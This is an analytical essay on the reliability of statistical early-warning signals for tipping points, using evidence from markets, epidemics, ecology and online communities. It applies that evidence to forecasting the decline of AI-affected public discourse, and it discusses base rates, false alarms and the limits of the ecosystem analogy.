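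Stock markets have long daily records and several well-known crashes. In *Lack of Critical Slowing Down Suggests that Financial Meltdowns Are Not Critical*, Guttal, Raghavendra and colleagues (2016) found 16 strong upward trends in variance in 115 years of the Dow Jones index. Nine came before a crash or a smaller crisis, including all four major crashes (1929, 1987, 2000 and 2008), and seven were false alarms. According to the dates they list, the false alarms lasted about eight years in total, or 7 per cent of the period.

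Autocorrelation gave no strong signal before any of these events. Guttal and colleagues conclude that crashes come from growing shocks to the market rather than from slower recovery. If so, variance was useful for a reason unrelated to tipping points.

Diks, Hommes and Wang (2018), in *Critical slowing down as an early warning signal for financial crises?*, show how easily ordinary significance tests produce false alarms. They examined four crises using six financial series, three indicators and two lengths of record, which gave 36 trends. A standard test, which ignores the overlap between neighbouring windows, found 34 of the trends significant at the 5 per cent level, but 22 of those were downward, the opposite of what the theory predicts.

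When the researchers instead compared each trend with 1,000 surrogate series, made by shuffling the daily price changes, only two of the 36 remained significant. One of these lost significance when they corrected for a change in the distribution of the data. That left the rise in autocorrelation before the crash of October 1987, with a p-value of 0.045. Among 36 tests at the 5 per cent level, chance would produce about two significant results.

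The evidence from COVID-19 is mostly about missed warnings. Dablander, Heesterbeek and colleagues calculated ten indicators for 27 European countries in *Overlapping timescales obscure early warning signals of the second COVID-19 wave* (2022). In theory, nine of the ten should rise before a new wave. Of the 270 trends, only 22 rose significantly and 61 fell, and 11 countries had no significant rise in any indicator. Infections began to spread faster again before the first wave had died down, so the indicators were still falling from the first wave when the second approached.

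The simulations also show why an indicator that scores well in a comparison may not give a useful alarm. Under conditions like those of 2020, variance fell whether or not a second wave was coming, but it fell less when one was coming. Someone with many examples of both outcomes could use that difference to tell them apart. The usual test only checks whether an indicator has risen, and in the simulations it detected almost none of the coming waves. An analyst of public discourse would have the same problem, with one falling indicator and no past examples to compare it with.

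*Early warning signal reliability varies with COVID-19 waves* (O'Brien and Clements, 2021) reports better results with a different method. On average, its indicators missed 62 per cent of first waves, 27 per cent of second waves and 22 per cent of third waves. But O'Brien and Clements did not detrend the case counts, so some warnings may reflect only rising case numbers, as in Jäger and Füllsack's curves. Such warnings may still help a health ministry, which wants to know about growth whatever its cause. The paper gives no false-alarm rate. According to the review *The potential of resilience indicators to anticipate infectious disease outbreaks*, an earlier study that reported success in seven of nine countries did not give one either.

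### Why most warnings are false when shifts are rare

Three quarters of Smit and Snippe's warnings were correct, partly because more than half of their participants relapsed. If only 10 per cent had relapsed, 22 per cent of the same method's warnings would have been correct.

The r/place system had a much lower false-alarm rate, 3.6 per cent, and caught half of the transitions in its 20-minute range. Suppose an indicator for online communities did equally well, and 1 per cent of communities were about to shift. Among 10,000 communities, it would flag 50 of the 100 that were about to shift and about 356 of the other 9,900. Only 50 of the 406 warnings, about 12 per cent, would be correct. For half the warnings to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.5 per cent.

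Stricter thresholds reduce false alarms, sometimes with little loss in detection. In *Including trait-based early warning signals helps predict population collapse*, more than half of the tests on stable populations gave false positives when the threshold was one standard deviation above the running average. With a threshold of two standard deviations, the rate fell to about 10 per cent, and the method still detected up to 65 per cent of collapses. The table applies the error rates from several studies to two base rates.

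| Method | Shifts caught | False-alarm rate | Correct warnings if 10% of cases shift | Correct warnings if 1% shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained system on r/place | 50% | 3.6% | 61% | 12% |
| Population collapse, stricter threshold | 65% | 10% | 42% | 6% |
| Restlessness before relapse | 68% | 26% | 22% | 3% |
| Autocorrelation in one mood measure | 44% | 27% | 15% | 2% |
| Autocorrelation in any mood measure | 89% | 62.5% | 14% | 1% |

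Two methods can get similar results on some summary scores even when one method's warnings are much more likely to be correct. Du Plessis and colleagues recommend informedness, which is the share of shifts caught minus the false-alarm rate, because it doesn't depend on how common shifts are. The r/place system scores 0.46 and the restlessness method 0.42, but when only 1 per cent of cases shift, a warning from the r/place system is almost five times as likely to be correct as one from the restlessness method.

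Nobody knows the base rate for society-wide discourse. Du Plessis and colleagues suggest that climate researchers estimate theirs from models, evidence about the distant past and expert judgement. For discourse, some of the available models have a tipping point and others don't, so any estimate would rest largely on judgement.

A monitoring programme that checks 20 indicators every month for ten years runs 2,400 tests. At a 5 per cent false-alarm rate, it should expect 120 false alarms even if nothing is wrong. In a typical month, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 64 per cent if the indicators were independent. Because rolling windows overlap, false alarms would tend to come in runs, and a run of several months could be mistaken for confirmation of a real decline.

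The programme could set a threshold strict enough to keep the chance of any false alarm in ten years below 5 per cent. Each test would then need a false-alarm rate of about 0.002 per cent. If the indicators have a bell-shaped distribution, a shift that would be detected half of the time with a 5 per cent false-alarm rate per test would be detected less than 1 per cent of the time with this stricter threshold, so the programme would miss nearly every shift of that size.

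### When a weak warning is worth acting on

A warning that is probably false can still justify action. Let p be the probability of a shift, C the cost of acting and L the loss that acting would avoid if the shift is real. Without action, the expected avoidable loss is p × L, so acting is worthwhile when

p > C / L

Suppose supporting a community's expert contributors costs £1 million and would avoid a £20 million loss if the community is about to collapse. The platform should then act if the probability of collapse is above 5 per cent. In the earlier example, a warning raises the probability of a shift from 1 to 12 per cent, so the platform should act, even though 88 per cent of such warnings are false. If the support cost £5 million, the threshold would be 25 per cent, and the platform should not act on this warning alone.

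If the platform never acts, 100 of the 10,000 communities collapse, at a cost of £2 billion. If it acts on every warning, it spends £406 million and still loses £1 billion from the 50 collapses that the indicator misses, for a total of about £1.4 billion. Supporting every community would cost £10 billion.

A warning is useful only if it can change the decision. In this example, the probability of a shift is 0.5 per cent when the indicator gives no warning. If C/L is below 0.5 per cent, the platform should act even without a warning, and if it is above 12 per cent, the platform should not act even after one. Du Plessis and colleagues likewise note that an action with benefits and no costs needs no early-warning system. Saving public copies of a forum's archive might come close to being such an action.

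Boettiger and Hastings support weighing costs in this way in their follow-up, *No early warning signals for stochastic transitions* (2013). The costs are hard to estimate. False alarms can make people stop believing later warnings, which adds to C, and an action that only partly works reduces L. The costs and benefits also fall on different people. A platform that loses advertising income and a public that loses a source of knowledge would have different thresholds, so Du Plessis and colleagues recommend separate warnings for different users.

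### Setting a deadline

All these calculations require a time limit, so Du Plessis and colleagues define a warning as a prediction that a shift will begin within a stated period. The length of that period affects how many warnings count as correct. Nine of Guttal and colleagues' 16 stock-market warnings came before a crisis, but two of those nine began more than three years early. If a crisis had to begin within one year of the start of a warning, only seven of the 16 would count as correct.

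A longer deadline makes a warning more likely to come true, partly because the base rate rises. If the chance of a shift is 1 per cent a year, it is nearly 10 per cent over ten years. But a longer deadline also leaves more time for whatever is driving the shift to change, which could make the forecast wrong.

The deadline also has to leave time to act. Du Plessis and colleagues separate the time needed to reach a decision from the time needed to carry it out. If a platform takes six months to approve a plan and 18 months to recruit experts, a warning that a collapse will come within a year is too late for that plan. The platform could still prepare for the collapse, for example by recording what its experts know before they leave.

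A testable warning about discourse would therefore name an event, a probability and a date. An example is a 12 per cent chance that the share of false claims corrected within a week will halve on a particular platform by the end of 2029. One such forecast can't show whether 12 per cent was the right figure, but if about 12 out of a hundred such forecasts for different communities came true, that could suggest it was.

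## Where the comparison with ecosystems fails

Error rates from patients, markets and simulations are a poor guide to public discourse unless the theory behind the indicators applies to it. Du Plessis and colleagues list four conditions, which concern the driver, the noise, the data and the trend. Discourse shaped by AI has trouble meeting each of them, though defenders of the comparison have a partial answer in each case.

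### A driver that jumps

The first condition is that the system passes through a bifurcation slowly, meaning that the driver barely changes in the time a disturbance takes to fade. If disturbances to discourse last for months, ChatGPT's release and Meta's emergency changes around the 2020 election were both too fast to meet this condition.

The fold equation shows how a series of jumps can tip a system. With m = 1, the stable state lies 2 units above the edge. If the stable state and the edge both suddenly shift up by 1.5 units, the system is still above the new edge and recovers. But a second jump of the same size tips the system if it comes within 1.1 time units of the first, about twice the recovery time of 0.5. If the recovery time were 9.5 months, as in an earlier example, two such jumps less than about 21 months apart would tip the system, and AI companies release new models more often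 than that. The indicators would give no warning, because the recovery rate at the stable state is 2 throughout.

Adoption of AI tools among developers has hardly been slow relative to the recovery time of 9.5 months, even if, as defenders of the comparison can argue, people adopt new tools more gradually than companies release them. The share of developers not using AI tools fell from 56 to 21 per cent in two years, or about 14 percentage points every 9.5 months.

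Another answer is to build indicators designed for drivers that change quickly. *Koopman early warning signals for bifurcation and rate-induced tipping* (2026) does this with a method that describes a nonlinear system through linear rules for how its measurements change, and tests it on toy data and a simulated Atlantic circulation. Du Plessis and colleagues describe another approach, tracking how close the system is to a moving threshold, which requires a reliable model of the system and knowledge of how the driver will change. Climate researchers can use emissions scenarios to represent future changes in the driver, but AI companies rarely publish their release plans.

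Social systems can also change course without any known warning. *Social tipping points and Earth systems dynamics* (Bentley, Maddison and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of British banks. Their number grew by about 2.7 per cent a year until 1810, then shrank by about 1.2 per cent a year for two centuries, which would leave about 9 per cent of the 1810 number. Bentley and colleagues found no early-warning signal before 1810, and nothing recorded by observers at the time that would have predicted the change. Fewer banks need not mean less banking, but shared knowledge could likewise begin a long decline without warning.

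### Shocks that persist, and shocks with a purpose

The second condition is that the noise is small and simple, typically a stream of independent shocks. News stories run for days and set off other stories. Suppose the system keeps a fraction φ of its deviation from one record to the next, and each shock keeps a fraction ρ of the previous one. The lag-1 autocorrelation is then

(φ + ρ) / (1 + φρ)

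If stories start to last longer, so that ρ rises from 0 to 0.5, the autocorrelation rises from 0.37 to 0.73 even though φ is still 0.37 (m = 0.25 in the first table) and recovery is as fast as before. An analyst who assumed that shocks were independent would conclude that m had fallen to about 0.02, close to the tipping point.

*Quantifying resilience and the risk of regime shifts under strong correlated noise* (Heßler and Kamps, 2022) presents a method for this kind of noise that estimates the pull back to the stable state directly, and applies it to a simulated ecological model. In the linear model above, however, φ and ρ are interchangeable. A system with φ = 0.5 and ρ = 0.37 has the same autocorrelation at every lag as one with the two values swapped, so the series alone can't show which number describes recovery. Analysts of discourse may be better able than oceanographers to tell them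 apart, because they can count news stories separately and estimate ρ from those counts.

Deliberate shocks are harder to deal with. Sobkowicz (2026), in *Below the Surface*, a paper on the resilience of science, argues that an adaptive adversary is the most important difference from physical and ecological systems. Such an adversary can look for the weakest part of a system and direct its effort there. Nine shocks of 0.25 in quick succession typically add up to about 0.75 if their directions are random, but to 2.25 if somebody pushes the same way each time, which is enough to tip the fold system even at m = 1. Sobkowicz proposes adding an explicit adversary to simulations and testing defences from the attacker's side, but has not yet done so for this model.

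### One system and its near copies

The third condition is enough good data, but the world has only one global information system. *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions* (2012) found that common indicators can have severe error rates when researchers lack replicates, controls or hindsight, even under favourable assumptions.

Defenders can treat languages, countries and online communities as partial replicates. This has already worked for measuring the size of a change, as in the comparison of Stack Overflow with similar sites. For measuring a slow loss of stability, the copies may be too closely linked. If the errors in n communities' indicators have a correlation of c with each other, the average is only as precise as one from

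n / (1 + (n − 1)c)

independent communities. With 50 communities and a correlation of 0.3, that is 3.2. Adding more communities can't raise it above 3.3. If the communities come to rely on the same few AI systems and the correlation rises to 0.6, the 50 are worth only 1.6.

Communities can also differ too much in other ways to be pooled. Global Tipping Points notes that even two communities in the same country differ in their power structures, access to information and capacity to adapt, all of which can affect how a tipping point appears. An analyst who pooled their data might average a community that was losing stability with several that were not.

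### Forces that pull in opposite directions

Part of the fourth condition is that the driver follows a consistent trend. As AI use grows, platforms change their moderation, governments regulate and users learn to distrust what they read. These responses make forecasts less certain and can also weaken the link between the indicators and the danger.

Dai, Korolev and Gore (2015), in *Relation between stability and resilience determines the performance of early warning signals*, tested such signals in yeast. The cells break down sugar outside their walls and share the product, so a population that becomes too sparse collapses. In one experiment the researchers diluted the yeast by 10 per cent more each day, and in another they cut the sugar by 20 per cent a day. Both sets of populations collapsed within weeks. The coefficient of variation rose clearly before the collapses (tau 0.71 and 0.59),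 but the upward trends in autocorrelation time were not significant.

Dai and colleagues distinguish stability, the recovery rate after a small disturbance, from resilience, the largest loss a population can survive. In a model of a yeast population, they reduced the number of cells the environment could support while diluting the population less. Under some conditions, resilience fell but stability rose, so the warning signals faded as the population came closer to collapse.

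A small change to the fold equation shows how this can happen:

dx/dt = c(m − x²)

The recovery rate is now 2c√m, but the distance to the edge is still 2√m. Suppose a platform loses many of its volunteer fact-checkers, so that m falls from 1 to 0.25, and gives the rest AI tools that triple the speed of correction, so that c rises from 1 to 3. The recovery rate rises from 2 to 3 and the lag-1 autocorrelation falls from 0.14 to 0.05, but the largest shock the platform can survive falls by half.

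Dai and colleagues suggest that even a crude model may be enough to show whether stability and resilience change together in a given system. For discourse, an analyst would have to model moderation and user behaviour as well as AI use. *Modelling coupled human–environment complexity for the future of the biosphere* reports that human responses can weaken the usual warning signals in models of ecosystems, although social data often predict the shifts better than environmental data.

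### No agreed healthy state

Lake managers make a value judgement when they prefer clear water to turbid water, but they can agree on how much algae a lake contains. Researchers on social tipping points have no comparable measure. *Defining tipping points for social-ecological systems scholarship* (Milkoreit, Hodbod and colleagues, 2018) found 23 distinct features in definitions of "tipping point" across the sciences. *Automated Detection and Structuring of Social Tipping Point Evidence* (2026) reports that some researchers add intent and desirability to the definition of social tipping. It also reports that guidelines for case studies require evidence of a feedback mechanism as well as fast change.

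Average trust in scientists might look stable while a particular group stops acting on scientific advice. Sobkowicz cites a survey of almost 72,000 people in 68 countries that found moderately high trust in scientists. He also cites a 2019 survey in which 7 per cent of people worldwide disagreed that vaccines are safe, compared with 33 per cent in France. Nobody knows what the healthy values of these measures would be, so Sobkowicz would track changes in them instead of their levels. That still leaves open which changes are bad, because a fall in trust is an improvement when the source deserves less trust.

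Defenders can choose a narrower measure that most people would accept, such as how quickly a community corrects claims that later evidence clearly refutes. This reduces the disagreement over values but leaves out much of what people mean by healthy discourse, including whether the community asks good questions.

### People react to warnings

Unlike algae, people respond to published forecasts. Bentley and colleagues point out that knowledge of a tipping point can affect how a financial crisis develops without making the crisis more predictable. Suppose a forum has 1,000 volunteers who each stay only if they expect at least 600 others to stay. The forum survives if everyone expects the rest to stay, but a public warning that half are likely to leave could empty it, even if the warning was based on a statistical accident.

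Reactions to warnings also distort the record of how well an indicator works, and can make a harmful warning system look more accurate than a useful one. In the earlier example of 10,000 communities, 50 of 406 warnings were correct, or 12 per cent. If platforms act on the warnings and save 40 of those 50 communities, only 10 warnings will seem correct, or about 2 per cent. If the warnings instead frighten people away and destroy 20 flagged communities that would have survived, 70 will seem correct, or 17 per cent.

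Researchers could separate these effects by keeping a random sample of warnings secret and recording what happens. The communities those warnings concern would go without help, which may be hard to justify when help is cheap.

A false alarm about the collapse of shared knowledge could also damage the trust it was meant to protect. Global Tipping Points says that failed predictions, such as Paul Ehrlich's 1968 forecast of famine, caused public mistrust and gave critics an easy target.

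### Measurements that people and AI can change

An indicator becomes a target once money or regulation depends on it. Suppose people correct 600 of 1,000 false claims on a platform within a week. If the platform reclassifies 200 of the uncorrected claims as opinion, its correction rate rises from 60 to 75 per cent with no extra corrections. A group that wanted to cause alarm could lower the rate by posting hundreds of false claims too obscure for anyone to check.

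Sobkowicz describes a similar problem in research funding. Final reports describe nearly every funded project as a success, because the researcher, the university and the funding agency all benefit. The reported results therefore vary too little to give a warning. He also cites evidence that governments and automated accounts have amplified both sides of scientific controversies, which could make a debate look less stable than it is among the people taking part.

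AI complicates the measurements even when nobody intends to manipulate them, because language models now often classify the text as well as write some of it. For example, they classified the WildChat concepts and the difficulty of Stack Overflow questions. A new version of the classifier can shift the series at the same time as new AI tools change what people write, whereas nutrients entering a lake do not alter the sensor that measures its chlorophyll.

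Analysts can limit this by applying one version of the classifier to the whole record. But an old model may mislabel new slang and topics, so people would need to check a sample of its labels every year. Outside audits and repeated surveys would also help against deliberate manipulation, but they would bring back the expense and slow sampling that platform data were supposed to avoid.

### Decline that only accumulates

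Losses that only accumulate leave no recovery for the indicators to measure. Sobkowicz borrows a model of such losses from engineering, where tiny cracks build up in a bridge under normal traffic until it suddenly fails. Let ω be the share of capacity already lost and σ the load. The remaining capacity has to carry the whole load, so the effective load is σ/(1 − ω), and damage grows as

dω/dt = C·(σ/(1 − ω))^ν

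where C sets the speed of damage and ν its sensitivity to load. In a community of experts, ω could be the share who have left without successors and σ the amount of work that needs checking. Each departure leaves more work for the rest, who then leave sooner.

The equation has the solution

(1 − ω)^(ν + 1) = 1 − t/T

where T is the time of collapse. Suppose ν is 3 and collapse takes 40 years. The community loses only 16 per cent of its capacity in the first 20 years and 44 per cent in the first 36, then loses the remaining 56 per cent in the last four. The load stays the same throughout. A load 10 per cent higher would bring the collapse forward by ten years.

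This looks like a tipping point, but no slowing down comes before it. If an accident removes a few extra experts, the gap between this community and an otherwise identical one widens from the start. An analyst would learn more by counting the experts. With ν = 3, the fourth power of the remaining capacity falls in a straight line, so the analyst could extrapolate from the count in year 20 and get the right date. An analyst who wrongly assumed that ν was 1 would extrapolate the square instead and forecast year 68.

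Separate losses can also compound. Sobkowicz's model describes science by its capacity for discovery, its capacity for verification, public trust and human capital. In one version, overall capacity is the product of the fractions that remain of each. If all four have fallen by 20 per cent, 41 per cent of overall capacity is left. An adversary who then raised the loss of trust to 80 per cent would reduce overall capacity to 10 per cent.

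Sobkowicz estimates that the loss of institutional memory, such as when an archive closes or a chain of mentors is broken, is irreversible and takes a very long time to appear in data. He expects human capital to recover slowly or not at all, but considers funding problems reversible. These are his own estimates, and he has not fitted his engineering model to any data. He presents it as a source of hypotheses and uses the ecological model alongside it because damage in the engineering model is permanent.

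Whether the standard indicators apply depends on whether lost capacity heals. Suppose training replaces lost experts at a rate hω, so that damage heals in proportion to its size. With ν = 3, the equation then has a stable state as long as Cσ³ is below about 0.105h. At that limit, with a quarter of capacity lost, the stable state disappears in a fold and recovery slows to zero. The standard indicators would then apply again, at least in principle. But if it takes ten years to train an expert, h is 0.1 a year. Even the fastest recovery then takes a decade, and the indicators would need a century or more of records.

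### What defenders propose, and what they have tested

One proposal is to follow several variables at once. *Early Warning Signs in Social-Ecological Networks* (Suweis and D'Odorico, 2014) shows in theory that the largest entry in a network's covariance matrix, which records how its parts vary individually and together, can rise before the network becomes unstable. But in field data from the nine-lake study, the best multivariate indicators did little better than chance.

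Another approach is to train a model on many small systems, as Falmagne and colleagues did with r/place. This approach has been tested best so far, because their model also worked on the following year's game. When real examples are scarce, researchers can train on simulations, but Falmagne and colleagues warn that a model trained this way can learn only the patterns built into them. Du Plessis and colleagues report that deep-learning models often detect tipping points earlier than the standard indicators but still tend to raise false alarms on cases unlike their training data.

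The most modest proposal is to use the indicators to measure resilience instead of to forecast. Dakos, Carpenter and colleagues (2015), in *Resilience indicators*, suggest using them to rank lakes or reefs by how easily they could tip. *Modeling social resilience* (2023) likewise lists slower recovery and rising autocorrelation as possible signs that a social system is losing resilience. A platform could use such a ranking to decide which communities to help first, without predicting when any of them would tip.

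In the yeast experiments, the coefficient of variation rose as resilience fell, but for the same loss of resilience it rose more under dilution than under sugar shortage. Ranking communities by this measure could therefore give the wrong order if one forum is losing its experts while another is filling up with AI-written posts. Comparing communities under the same pressure would be safer. Even a real slowdown in recovery may be of little practical use, as *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings* (2026) reports for collapsing honey bee colonies.

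Bentley and colleagues would concentrate on individual thresholds and social connections instead. Suppose 100 people will each share a rumour once a certain number of others have, and their thresholds are 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The first person shares it, the second follows, and so on until all 100 have. If the second person's threshold is 2 instead of 1, the rumour stops after one person, although the average threshold has changed by only 0.01. No statistic based on the group's average would reveal that difference. Detecting it would require knowing how each person responds to others, which platforms may be able to estimate from past behaviour but outside researchers usually can't.
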